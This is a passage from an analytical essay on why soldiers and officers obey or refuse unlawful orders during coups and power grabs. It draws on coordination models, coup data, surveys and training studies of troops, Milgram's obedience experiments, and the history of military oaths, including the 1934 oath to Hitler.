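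A plotter can win by raising s alone, without changing anyone's conscience or any penalty. The plotters in Singh's account do this when they announce over the radio that the generals are with them. He calls it "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. An officer with a threshold of 0.36 who puts the plotters' chances at 30 percent would refuse, but she would obey if a confident broadcast raised her estimate to 50 percent.

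Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. That fits the model, since people are more likely to believe a general who claims to have the army behind him. Singh's main case, according to Anderson (2016), is Ghana, where coups mostly pitted soldiers against a sitting government. A president trying to stay in office probably has an easier time, because everybody already assumes that the army obeys him, and his opponents have to overturn that assumption.

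Officers ordered to put down protests face a similar problem. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (Dragu and Lupu, 2018) models a leader who orders his security agents to repress a movement. Once the movement is strong enough, the outcome depends on whether the agents coordinate on carrying out the order. An agent who expects the others to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and distinguish it from two more familiar reasons to disobey, fear of punishment and a sense that repression is wrong. In the officer's formula, those two reasons correspond to the penalties and m, and expectations enter through s.

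Dragu and Lupu find that expectations could restrain repression most in regimes between full democracy and full dictatorship, which they say may help explain why legal rules might work especially well there. They assume the opposition movement is already powerful, so a leader who moves early against a small opposition may not face this restraint.

If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a measure is public. Suppose an army raises every officer's m from 1 to 3, but nobody notices that the others have changed. An officer who still expects a refusal rate of 10 percent puts the grab's chance of success at 0.99, far above her new threshold of 0.50, so she obeys. If the army instead raises m through a course that every officer attends, where she hears her classmates say what they would refuse to do, the course can also raise the p she expects, and might take her past the tipping point.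 An oath that a whole regiment takes together could have the same effect, but only if its members believe that the others mean it.

Expectations can change within days. In *The temporal dynamics of anti-government protests and security force insubordination*, the political scientist Nennstiel points out that security forces often change course during a single wave of protest, which their long-standing relationship with the regime can't easily explain. She argues that growing and spreading protests make the opposition look stronger, which makes later disobedience more likely. She proposes to test this with daily data from authoritarian countries over two decades, and to check whether the effect differs where the media are freer.

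### What a ruler can promise and threaten

So far P has covered only punishment, but the officer cares about the gap between what obedient and disobedient people get once the ruler has won, and rewards for obedience widen that gap too. In his 2018 work on repression, Scott Tyson treats it as an agency problem, in which a ruler has to get other people to do something that he wants and they may not. According to the University of Rochester's *Game theorist Scott Tyson puzzles over what makes autocrats successful*, his central question is how the ruler compensates the group that does the repressing, whether with money, more say over policy, or a reorganisation of the government in its favour.

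*Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) places Tyson's paper among models of coordination and commitment problems between rulers and their agents. The two problems are connected. A ruler who promises promotions after he wins can deliver them only if he does win, so an officer who doubts his victory also doubts the reward. Even if he wins, he might not keep his promise. Anything that lowers her estimate of s therefore makes his bribes less attractive and his threats less frightening.

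Dragu and Gieczewski model a less visible form of disobedience. A ruler gives his security service a budget, and the service decides how much to spend on protecting him and how much to steal. He can't see or punish the choice. The service has a reason to protect him only because it would lose a share of its gains if he fell. When the budget is 0.8 on their scale and the service is fully competent, it spends about a third of the budget on protecting him if it would lose 80 percent of its gains, and nothing if it would lose half. So a large, expensive security service may do very little to protect the ruler.

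Their example is East Germany, where the Stasi had grown into the largest secret police in the world relative to population. On 8 October 1989 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and his security minister, Erich Mielke, ordered mass arrests under a scheme called Plan X, and local Stasi offices ignored the order. They attribute the Stasi's failure to corruption and similar problems. The local offices may also simply have thought the regime was finished.

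How well a ruler's threats work depends on how quickly he can punish people as well as how severely. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models people who get a chance to act at separate random moments and an opponent who can punish them at a cost to himself. They coordinate if he reacts slowly, but if he reacts quickly enough, he can under certain conditions deter them whatever his budget. I think this is because the first person to act is alone until the second one does, and a quick opponent makes that wait very dangerous.

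In Jehiel and Leduc's (2026) later model of protest, punishment stops deterring people once enough of them have joined, because there is "safety in numbers". Both models describe activists and others acting together without a chain of command, so applying them to officers takes some care. But the second model qualifies the claim that P stays where the ruler sets it. A large number of refusers might lower P, even though no law can, because a new ruler can jail one brigade commander much more easily than he can jail four in ten and keep a working army.

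A ruler can also punish refusal on the spot, without waiting to see who wins. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which soldiers on opposing sides sometimes settle into a local peace. It finds that both peace and fighting can sustain themselves while commanders enforce weakly, but only fighting survives above a certain level of enforcement. The officer's formula has a similar cutoff. If refusing brings an extra immediate penalty E, her threshold becomes (m + L − F − E) / (P + L − F). With the starting numbers, she never refuses once E reaches 5, even if she is sure that all her colleagues will. A military policeman standing behind her with a pistol can impose a penalty that large, but the ruler must then find one more obedient person for every officer being watched.

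### What the record of coups can tell us

This is hard to test because nobody records what officers expected during the attempt. Baker and colleagues try to test it indirectly, using data on coup attempts in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. They assume that attempts classified as conspiracies had very few participants and that those classified as popular included nearly everybody who might have joined.

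| Type of attempt | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Popular | 11 | 71 |

The pattern fits the idea that numbers decide coups, but the labels are crude, as the authors acknowledge. The zero in the first row is suspicious because it is what one would expect if coders mostly applied the label "conspiracy" to plots that the authorities uncovered before anybody moved.

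They also use these labels to estimate the error in each person's private impression of the government's strength. The error is about as large as the real variation in strength between governments, and around 1.75 times as large in versions that take account of each country's circumstances. If that is even roughly right, people deciding whether to join a coup know very little, and they don't all act alike in most coups. Some join attempts that were bound to fail, and others stay out of ones that succeed.

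A further difficulty is that people may think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which a simpler theory that assumes this often predicts behaviour better. An officer who reasons this way starts by guessing what an ordinary colleague does by habit when an order arrives. In most armies the habit is to obey, and she would need a strong reason to guess otherwise.

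## What training on unlawful orders changes

An officer who expects her colleagues to obey out of habit has a strong reason to obey too. Armies spend months building that habit and then a few hours teaching when to refuse. Those hours might teach a soldier that she has to refuse some orders, help her recognise an unlawful order when it arrives as a routine instruction, lead her to decide in advance that she would refuse it, and lead her to actually refuse when the order comes. Each of these can happen without the next, and researchers have measured what soldiers know and intend far more often than what they do.

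### What the courses contain

Soldiers usually learn the law of war in a class or an online module. The Geneva Conventions require states to teach the conventions to their armed forces, so most armies have some training of this kind. The US Army's lessons for operational units cover the rules of engagement (a force's instructions on when it may fire), forbidden conduct in combat and the handling of detainees, according to Task & Purpose's *Here is the training that the Army says is no longer mandatory*. Some units add exercises in which role-players act as villagers or prisoners and soldiers must decide what to do with them.

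Armies also send legal advisers into the field. In the United States these are judge advocates, uniformed lawyers who advise commanders on plans and targets. A private can't easily consult one during an operation, and the lawyer may already have approved his order. Some civilian lawyers advise individual soldiers, which helps a soldier who already suspects a problem and has time to call. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* is a reference book for these lawyers and for judge advocates.

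Since 2025, American soldiers have had less assurance of getting even basic law-of-war training. That April, the Army announced a shorter list of mandatory training and let each commander decide whether to include law-of-war lessons for operational units. Army Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025) reported a cut from 27 items to 16, while the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) reported a cut from 24 to 17. The Army has no office that tracks the effects. In May 2024, it had already dropped nearly 350 hours of online courses that soldiers needed for promotion, some of them on the law of armed conflict.

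On 30 September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (until that month, secretary of defense), extended the approach to all the services. In the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), he told them to link mandatory training directly to warfighting or to consolidate it, hold it less often or drop it. According to *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*, a commentary from Homeland Security Newswire, he also purged the top ranks of the judge advocates, the military's lawyers, soon after taking office, and in March 2026 he ordered an overhaul of the military's legal offices.

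Soldiers had long complained about the mandatory modules, which many finished after working hours, so it's hard to say how much harm the cuts did. Geoffrey Corn, once the Army's senior law-of-war adviser, concedes that a yearly class makes nobody an expert. But he points out in *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster* that department policy still requires "periodic training" in the law of war, and he thinks soldiers will take optional training as a sign that their leaders don't take the law seriously. The change also leaves the decision about training to commanders, whose orders a soldier might one day have to refuse.

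Even the full set of lessons would have left out most of what a power grab involves. For example, a class on prisoners doesn't prepare a soldier for an order to guard a ballot warehouse. Protect Democracy (2026) quotes former service secretaries and retired four-star officers who warn that domestic deployments, "once extraordinary, have become increasingly routine", and that troops have been sent on missions ranging from immigration enforcement to "crime suppression" in cities.

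Police forces have developed a different kind of course, in which officers practise stopping a colleague who is about to do something wrong. In the mid-2010s the New Orleans police, then under a federal court's supervision, introduced EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous), which drew on the psychologist Ervin Staub's work on why some bystanders step in and others don't. Georgetown University's law school launched a national version, ABLE (Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement), in 2020. Officers on these courses start with a question or a quiet word and work up to physically stepping in. They also practise being stopped by a colleague and taking it as help.

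The killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis that year shows what the later steps are for. Thomas Lane, in his first week on the job, asked whether the officers should roll Floyd onto his side. Derek Chauvin, the senior officer, said no, and Lane went on holding Floyd's legs. Lane had noticed the problem and raised it, but he had no response ready when Chauvin refused.

### What 818 American troops answered

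The best-known evidence on what soldiers already know about unlawful orders is a survey of 818 active-duty American troops by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The lab ran it between 13 and 30 June 2025, five months before six members of Congress told troops in a video to refuse illegal orders. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them.

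That figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, by Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso, reports that 9 percent of the troops said they would "obey any order", 9 percent didn't know and 2 percent had no comment. That leaves exactly 80 percent, so the headline number seems to count everyone who gave any other answer. Carpenter and Santoso don't give the exact wording of the question, or explain how the lab found its 818 troops or how closely they resemble the force as a whole.

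The troops' written answers are more informative. When asked what makes an order unlawful, about 25 percent described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. These descriptions are close to the manifestly unlawful standard, but someone can repeat a standard without being able to apply it. Another 8 percent described immoral orders, which aren't always unlawful. Just over 40 percent gave specific examples. Harming civilians was the most common, named by 26 percent, and another 15 percent named other acts, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops.

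Few of the troops seem to have had a power grab in mind. Carpenter and Santoso mention several answers about American politics, without giving a percentage, and quote one about "oppression or harming U.S. civilians" and one about using the military for deportations. None of the answers they quote concerns an election, a court ruling or a legislature. More troops relied on international law than on US law to tell them what was illegal, and a few doubted that US law would remain useful. One predicted that new laws would allow Trump's illegal orders. International law is a good guide for soldiers ordered to shoot civilians, but it would help much less in a constitutional crisis because it barely covers who is entitled to be president.

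The lab also listed acts that US and international law forbid and asked which were so obviously unlawful that the respondents would have no choice but to disobey. A press summary, OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), gives these results:

| Act | Share who would have to disobey |
|---|---|
| Shooting unarmed civilians | 45% |
| Starving a civilian population | 43% |
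| Detaining people in inhumane conditions | 38% |
| Torturing prisoners | 37% |
| Firebombing a city | 35% |
| Detaining people indefinitely | 35% |
| Deporting people to a third country | 34% |
| Deporting people without due process | 27% |

Each act, even shooting unarmed civilians, was chosen by fewer than half of the soldiers surveyed. The question combined recognizing an illegal order with intending to refuse it, so a soldier who didn't choose an act may not have thought it plainly illegal, or may have thought so and expected to obey anyway. The fewest soldiers chose deportation without due process. Such a deportation is illegal because paperwork is missing, and the soldier who puts someone on the plane may never know that. Many orders in a power grab would be hard to recognize as illegal for the same reason.

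The lab's most useful result is that the order of the questions affected troops' answers. When asked straight away whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said yes. Among those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey, 56 percent said yes. If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In another part of the survey, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points.

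Briefly thinking about the duty to refuse unlawful orders can change what people say they would do, which is encouraging for course designers, but more than half still said they would drop the bomb. The test also came minutes after the prompt, and people who have just written a paragraph about refusing such orders may want to look consistent.

Events can also change opinions on such matters. In a separate survey by the lab and YouGov, the share of military-trained Americans who thought the president should keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points during the bombing campaign of the Iran crisis, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. The result of a single survey may therefore depend on the week it was taken.

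Some of the 818 also described how they would refuse. A few would confront their superiors, while others would ask questions, create a diversion, go absent without leave or fall "violently ill". The less confrontational methods are probably more realistic because they are safer. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question".

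### Ninety minutes with your own sergeant

Measuring the effect of a course requires comparing soldiers who have taken it with soldiers who haven't, which surveys of that kind don't do. The most detailed attempt at such a comparison comes from the Iraq war. In 2006 fewer than half of the American soldiers surveyed there said they would report a member of their unit for an ethical violation, and the 2007 figures were no better. The general commanding one division then ordered a training programme for everyone under him.

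Soldiers had told the survey teams that ordinary PowerPoint briefings didn't work. The new sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used film clips, such as a village search from *Platoon* and a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers must work out whether a child is a combatant. Each level of command taught the one below it from a script, so soldiers discussed the clips in small groups with the leaders they patrolled with.

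*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared anonymous answers collected from 397 soldiers of one brigade in August 2007 with anonymous answers from 421 soldiers of the same brigade three to four months after the training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
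| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Stopped a unit member from mistreating a non-combatant | 5.0% | 2.9% |

Chance could explain the changes in hitting and in stopping others, but not the other changes. Fewer soldiers stopped mistreatment after the training (last row), but there was also less of it to stop. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped some. Afterwards, 12 had seen it and 12 had stopped some. This doesn't show that everyone who saw abuse stepped in, because the numbers are small and the two groups of 12 may not be the same people.

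The study had no control group, and the later answers came from a different sample of soldiers. Warner and colleagues argue fairly well against one alternative explanation, that soldiers behave better as a deployment goes on. The later group had seen more combat, which was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and soldiers across Iraq who had been deployed longer were less willing to report a comrade. It is harder to rule out that soldiers whose own leaders had just told them what was expected may have learned mainly which answers to give. The survey was anonymous, which makes this less likely, but nobody checked the answers against complaints or investigations.

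Warner and colleagues credit the leaders for these results and think the particular film clips hardly mattered. That influence could help or hurt in a power grab. The share of soldiers who said they would report a comrade for not following General Orders, the commander's standing rules for the force, also rose, from 39 to 61 percent. The course seems to have taught soldiers to hold each other to the standards their commanders set. If the commander is breaking the law, the same method could make soldiers more willing to report a comrade who refuses to obey.

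The International Committee of the Red Cross has struggled with the same difficulty. Its 2004 study *The Roots of Behaviour in War* found that fighters often know and accept the rules but break them under the influence of their group and their superiors. It recommended clear orders and effective sanctions, and it rejected treating the combatant as a morally autonomous person. This is sensible advice for commanders who want to prevent massacres by their troops, but it doesn't help a soldier who is given unlawful orders. The 2018 follow-up, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, gave more weight to soldiers' own values and to what comrades teach each other informally. Andrew Bell's surveys of American officer cadets, at West Point and in university programmes, also suggest that training can change how future officers think it is acceptable to treat civilians, though these results, too, concern attitudes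 rather than behaviour.

Only one of these experiments deals directly with orders that threaten democracy. The political scientist Zach Oberfield asked American service members how they would respond to a president's anti-democratic orders (*Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, 2026). Some remained committed to following orders, and others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect.

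This is surprising because leaders seemed decisive in Iraq. The two results may be compatible, since a sergeant discussing a scene with ten soldiers he will patrol with tomorrow is quite different from a general issuing a statement. Soldiers may also think that Congress, not generals, should judge whether a president is acting constitutionally. If so, a course on domestic orders should teach soldiers which institutions can overrule a president and how to find out what they have decided. However, a bipartisan message may be hard to get in a real crisis, since a president who tries to stay in power usually has a party's support.

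### Two people who walk out

Obedience experiments by the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s point the same way. An experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In the baseline condition, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. In another version, each volunteer sat with two actors posing as fellow volunteers, one of whom refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers then continued to the end. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of the 20 volunteers reached the maximum. That fits Oberfield's result, since soldiers are in much the same position when Congress sends them a message against the president.

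One person's refusal may not be enough to get others to refuse. In a partial replication published in 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped the experiment once it was clear whether people would continue past 150 volts. In the basic version, 70 percent would have continued, compared with 63 percent of those who first watched another person refuse, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two experiments differ in their details, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits Granovetter's point that many people will act only after a second or third person has. A course that leads only one person in each company to refuse might therefore change very little.

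The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues studied how following orders affects people. Volunteers could earn a little money by pressing a key that gave another participant a mild but real shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. A tone followed each key press, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People usually judge the gap between an action and its result to be shorter when they act freely, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of how much in control people feel. Under orders, the volunteers gave longer estimates and their brains responded less to the tone. People who say they were only following orders may therefore be describing a real experience as well as making an excuse.

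Caspar later ran similar tests with military participants. Privates showed a weak sense of control even when they chose freely, but officer cadets near the end of their training did not. Training people to take responsibility for decisions may protect that sense of control, or people who become officers may have had it all along. The study couldn't rule out either explanation because it compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through training.

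The volunteers in all these experiments could leave the room. Milgram's participants risked an awkward conversation with a man they had just met, while a soldier who refuses risks prison, her career and the trust of the people she lives with, and she has had months of practice in obeying. Milgram's two rebels also refused without being punished, which showed the volunteer that refusing was safe. If military police had dragged them out of the room, the volunteer might have learned the opposite. At My Lai, two soldiers refused Calley's orders within sight of the others, but the shooting continued.

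Milgram's volunteers could also hear somebody screaming. The soldiers guarding a ballot warehouse would hear no screams, so they would have to notice that the order was wrong before they could find the courage to refuse it. But members of a platoon, unlike Milgram's volunteers, know each other and can agree beforehand on what they would do.

Evidence from real units is more limited, but it also suggests that the example of others matters. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied cases of troops who disobeyed illegal orders. She found that when some disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do so, and that refusers are most effective when they refuse openly.

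### Practising a refusal

The most promising training course would probably borrow from the police. Soldiers would practise saying no aloud to someone who outranks them, in front of the people they serve with. They would first ask for the order to be repeated, then ask for it in writing, then ask for its legal basis, and finally refuse. Their own sergeants and lieutenants would run the course, as in Iraq. Since the soldiers would all hear one another practise, each would have some reason to expect others to refuse too.

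The police courses EPIC and ABLE are an imperfect model for preparing people to resist a power grab. They mostly train officers to stop a colleague of similar rank from doing something their department forbids, so the department is on the side of the person who steps in. In a power grab, the whole chain of command may be on the other side. The courses' effects on conduct are also uncertain. Officers' opinions of a course are easy to collect, but successful interventions tend to leave no record because the misconduct never happened. In New Orleans, the department was making many other changes under court supervision while it used EPIC, so a fall in complaints or in the use of force there wouldn't show that EPIC caused it.

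Armies have reason to be cautious about this training, because soldiers who have practised refusing may refuse lawful orders, and a commander under fire can't stop to explain the legal ground for each one. One experiment could test both the training and this objection. An army could pick companies at random to take the course and, some months later, have an officer give every company, trained or not, two unannounced orders during an ordinary field exercise. One order would be unlawful, such as turning away legislators who show valid passes, and the other would be lawful but unwelcome, such as guarding ballot boxes after a disputed election. Observers would count how many soldiers obeyed, asked questions, stalled or refused. The course would have failed if it raised refusals of both orders equally.

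Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether any course makes a soldier more likely to refuse an unlawful order at home from a commander she is used to obeying. Warner and colleagues followed soldiers for a few months and asked about civilians. Oberfield asked about presidents, but only on paper.

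## Oaths and professional norms about whom the forces serve

Recruits usually swear an oath or make a pledge aloud soon after joining, in ranks with everyone who joined at the same time, and long before a course teaches them when to refuse an order. They may promise loyalty to a king, a constitution, a country or a single leader. A soldier who later gets a troubling order can ask whether that promise covers it.

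An oath to defend a constitution may make an officer feel worse about helping to overthrow it, which raises the moral cost of obeying (m in the officer's formula). It also gives the officer a reason for refusing that can be said out loud. A captain who tells her colonel "we both swore to defend the constitution" is appealing to a promise he made too, and he will find that harder to brush aside than her unease. And because the officers swore in front of one another, each knows what the others promised and knows that the others know it, so the captain may expect more of them to refuse.

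All of this works just as well for a ruler who gets to choose the words.

### Whom soldiers promise to serve

| Who swears | Loyal to | Promise about orders |
|---|---|---|
| German soldiers, 1934–45 | Adolf Hitler, by name | "unconditional obedience" to him |
| US officers | The Constitution | None, except to discharge the duties of their office faithfully |
| US enlisted troops | The Constitution | To obey the President and their officers, according to regulations and military law |
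| German soldiers today | The Federal Republic, and the law and liberty of the German people | None |
| British soldiers | The King, his heirs and successors | To obey all orders of the King and the officers set over them |

The wording of an oath is a poor guide to how an army behaves. The British oath is worded much like the German one of 1934, but the King acts on his ministers' advice, and the law behind military discipline lapses unless Parliament keeps renewing it. Swearing to a monarch may even help, because a prime minister who tried to stay in office by force couldn't claim that the soldiers had sworn loyalty to him. However, the oath doesn't mention Parliament, so it wouldn't remind soldiers of Parliament's role.

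American enlisted troops promise in the same sentence to defend the Constitution and to obey the President, with no guidance on what to do if the two conflict. Military law addresses this by requiring them to obey only lawful orders. Officers don't promise to obey anyone. Mark Hertling, a retired Army lieutenant general, argued in The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* that this difference is deliberate and that officers are "constitutional circuit breakers" whose job is to stop unlawful orders before they reach the ranks.

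This division of labour is sensible as long as the officers do their job. But an unlawful order reaches a private only after every officer above him has failed to stop it. He then has to decide for himself whether to obey, having sworn an oath that stresses obedience.

### The oath to Hitler

From August 1919, German soldiers swore loyalty to the constitution of the Weimar Republic and its lawful institutions. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they swore to serve their people and fatherland instead. On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, they began swearing obedience to Hitler himself.

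The defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, and his subordinate Walter von Reichenau came up with the oath to Hitler themselves, hoping that a personal bond would draw him towards the army and away from the Nazi Party. Blomberg admitted years later that he hadn't thought through its implications. The American journalist John Gunther reported in 1936 that thousands of officers had called in sick to avoid the ceremony and then had to swear when they came back. Even if he was right, hardly any of them seem to have concluded that their earlier oath to the constitution obliged them to do more than call in sick.

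Some people refused the new oath. The theologian Karl Barth lost his professorship for refusing, and the regime beheaded Franz Reinisch, an Austrian priest who would not swear it when the army called him up.

During the war, officers plotting against Hitler approached generals who agreed that he was ruining the country but said they couldn't break their oath. Defendants at Nuremberg later made the same plea, without success. It's hard to know how much weight to give such statements. A general who said this may have believed it, but he may also have been frightened or still hoped to win the war, and the oath was the most honourable of these reasons to give. Having a reason they can state to others helps people who want to do nothing as much as it helps people who want to refuse.

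The plotters against Hitler took the oath seriously. Soldiers had sworn loyalty to him personally, so his death would release them, which was one argument for killing him instead of arresting him. The orders that Claus von Stauffenberg and his colleagues sent out on 20 July 1944 began by announcing that Hitler was dead. That evening Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government district on their instructions, spoke to Hitler by telephone and turned his troops against the plotters. Remer learned from the call both that the man he had sworn to obey was alive and which side was going to win, and nobody can tell how much each influenced him.

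In 1952 Remer went on trial for calling the plotters traitors. The prosecutor, Fritz Bauer, argued that an oath of unconditional obedience to another person is immoral and therefore binds nobody. The court convicted Remer, and the case did a lot to restore the plotters' reputation in West Germany.

### Oaths in the laboratory

Economists have tested oaths mostly on honesty. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues invited participants to sign a solemn promise to tell the truth, then gave them chances to earn money by lying. Lies fell by half when the instructions also called false statements lies, and by less when the wording was neutral. In a later tax game, the oath led some people who would have cheated a little to report honestly, but it did not change the number who always cheated.

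An oath's wording also affects how well it works. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in another tax game. Ten significantly reduced evasion, and the best nearly halved it. The experts they consulted couldn't predict which oaths would work best.

*Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2018), also by Jacquemet and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the officers' problem. Pairs of players exchanged messages before a game that paid best when each relied on the other to cooperate. When everybody had first signed an oath to tell the truth, coordination rose by nearly half. Players also believed each other's messages more, as officers would need to if they were phoning each other on the night of a power grab.

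Nobody threatened these people, and they signed only minutes before they played, whereas a soldier's oath may be years old by the time it matters. American officers renew theirs at each promotion, but because promotion brings a pay rise, the ceremony probably reminds them more of their career than of the Constitution.

### What the constitution requires, and who decides

Telling the truth in a game has an obvious meaning, but people can disagree completely about how to defend a constitution. In 2009 Stewart Rhodes, a former paratrooper with a law degree from Yale, founded the Oath Keepers, a group that recruited current and former soldiers and police officers. He published a list of orders that members would never obey, much of which would fit into a course on unlawful orders. It included orders to disarm Americans, search homes without a warrant and blockade American cities.

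After the 2020 election, Rhodes publicly urged Trump to invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops inside the country. On 6 January 2021, Oath Keepers in combat gear entered the Capitol while Congress was meeting to certify Trump's defeat. A jury convicted Rhodes of seditious conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Trump commuted the sentence in January 2025. The members believed that their opponents had stolen the election, so they thought they were keeping the oath.

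An individual officer can go wrong in the same way. In 2010 Terrence Lakin, an Army doctor and lieutenant colonel, refused to deploy to Afghanistan because he thought that Barack Obama wasn't born in the United States and so couldn't be president. A court-martial sent him to prison. In *They Make You Take an Oath to the Constitution*, Joyner and Bracknell (2022) approve of the verdict, both because Lakin had his facts wrong and because lieutenant colonels don't decide who is president.

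Joyner and Bracknell also describe how the Supreme Court ruled against the government over wartime detainees in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Officers who had run the detention system in good faith repeatedly learned afterwards that it had been unconstitutional. A captain can't settle in an evening the kind of question that took lawyers four years. Joyner and Bracknell conclude that reminding officers of their duty to the Constitution "provides little guidance" when a president behaves irregularly.

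A commentary in Lawfare suggests a more usable reading, in which officers defend the Constitution by protecting the institutions it created, so that courts and elections settle disputes. An officer then has to find out which institution is entitled to decide and what it decided, rather than interpret the text herself. That rule would have stopped Lakin, and also the Oath Keepers, since dozens of courts had rejected the claims about the election by January 2021. It also fits Oberfield's finding that a message from Congress influenced troops when one from generals didn't. It works less well against a leader who spent years filling the courts with loyalists before seeking soldiers' help.

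### Rival ideas of a good officer

The most influential account of what officers owe politicians is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He wanted civilians to decide policy and officers to run military affairs, without interfering with each other. He thought officers with their own professional sphere would stay out of politics and obey whoever lawfully governs. Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told the podcast Wisconsin Law in Action (2026) that senior officers have often called the book their Bible.

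Hitler was also the hard case for Huntington. On Braver's account, Huntington saw the German generals as trapped between a duty to obey and a professional duty not to let Hitler wreck the army. Some resigned and came back, and some obeyed one day and disobeyed the next. Only one general resolved the conflict, by joining his regiment at the front and walking into enemy fire. Braver reasonably remarks that no academy can teach that solution.

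In the early 1950s the planners of West Germany's new army, among them Wolf Graf von Baudissin, developed *Innere Führung*, usually translated as leadership development and civic education. They wanted to limit what superiors could order and to make subordinates share responsibility for obeying. The soldier remains a "citizen in uniform" who can vote, join a political party and write directly to a commissioner whom parliament appoints to look after soldiers' rights. Since 1968 the constitution has given all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if nothing else can stop them. The army honours the July 1944 plotters against Hitler, and on the anniversary of the plot new recruits often make their pledge in Berlin, near the place where Stauffenberg died.

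No other large army has made disobedience as firmly a part of its tradition as Germany's has. Nobody can say how well this works, because no German chancellor has tried to seize power since the tradition began. It hasn't reached every soldier. In 2020 the defence minister disbanded a company of the army's special forces because of right-wing extremism.

American officers have been moving towards a third position, which puts the Constitution ahead of the chain of command. In response to Trump's threat in April 2026 to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran, Hertling said that an officer's loyalty is first to the Constitution, then to superiors as long as their orders are lawful, then to the soldiers under the officer's command (IBTimes UK, *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound To Reject Illegal Orders*, 2026). He added that these loyalties sometimes conflict, and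 that when a superior gives an unlawful order, officers "find a way to push back".

Hertling's ranking is clear enough for unlawful orders, but it doesn't settle what to do about a lawful order that damages the constitution. In June 2020, when Trump was considering using the Insurrection Act against protesters, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, sent the forces a memo reminding them of their oath. Braver reads it as a hint that they should disobey, although Milley later told Congress that a president could invoke the Act more or less at will. Army doctrine also extends refusal beyond unlawful orders, telling officers to reject orders that are "illegal, unethical or immoral".

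Braver thinks that this goes too far, but that strict obedience doesn't go far enough. Other professions differ on this: the American Medical Association tells doctors to put ethics above the law when the two conflict, while lawyers must follow the law. Braver proposes that officers disobey a lawful order only if it is patently unethical, meaning that the profession as a whole would see it as a flagrant breach. Examples include wearing a uniform to a political rally and Milley's 2020 walk with Trump to a photo opportunity near the White House, for which Milley apologised. Officers must openly tell the commander that they are refusing and accept a court-martial, where a panel of fellow officers might acquit them.

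The consensus Braver relies on forms slowly, in professional journals and classrooms. It would cover troops campaigning for a president, but it probably would not cover an unfamiliar order given at short notice when the generals disagree.

### Picking and choosing

The strongest argument against teaching forces to refuse unlawful orders comes from people who care about democracy. In *Crisis of Command*, Brooks, Golby and Urben (2021), two of whom are retired Army officers, warned that American generals already shape policy by controlling the options they offer and slowing down decisions they dislike. On this view, forces that learn to refuse unlawful orders also learn that their own judgment comes first, and will apply it to lawful orders they think foolish. Delay is one of the safest ways to resist a power grab, but generals can also use it against a president who wants to end a war.

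Some officers have claimed that the duty to disobey extends to immoral orders that are legal. In 2010 Andrew Milburn, a lieutenant colonel in the Marines, argued that officers must disobey such orders openly. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* reported the harsh criticism that followed. Critics of this view often cite the political scientist Peter Feaver, who holds that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. Their most extreme worry is a coup like Turkey's in 1980.

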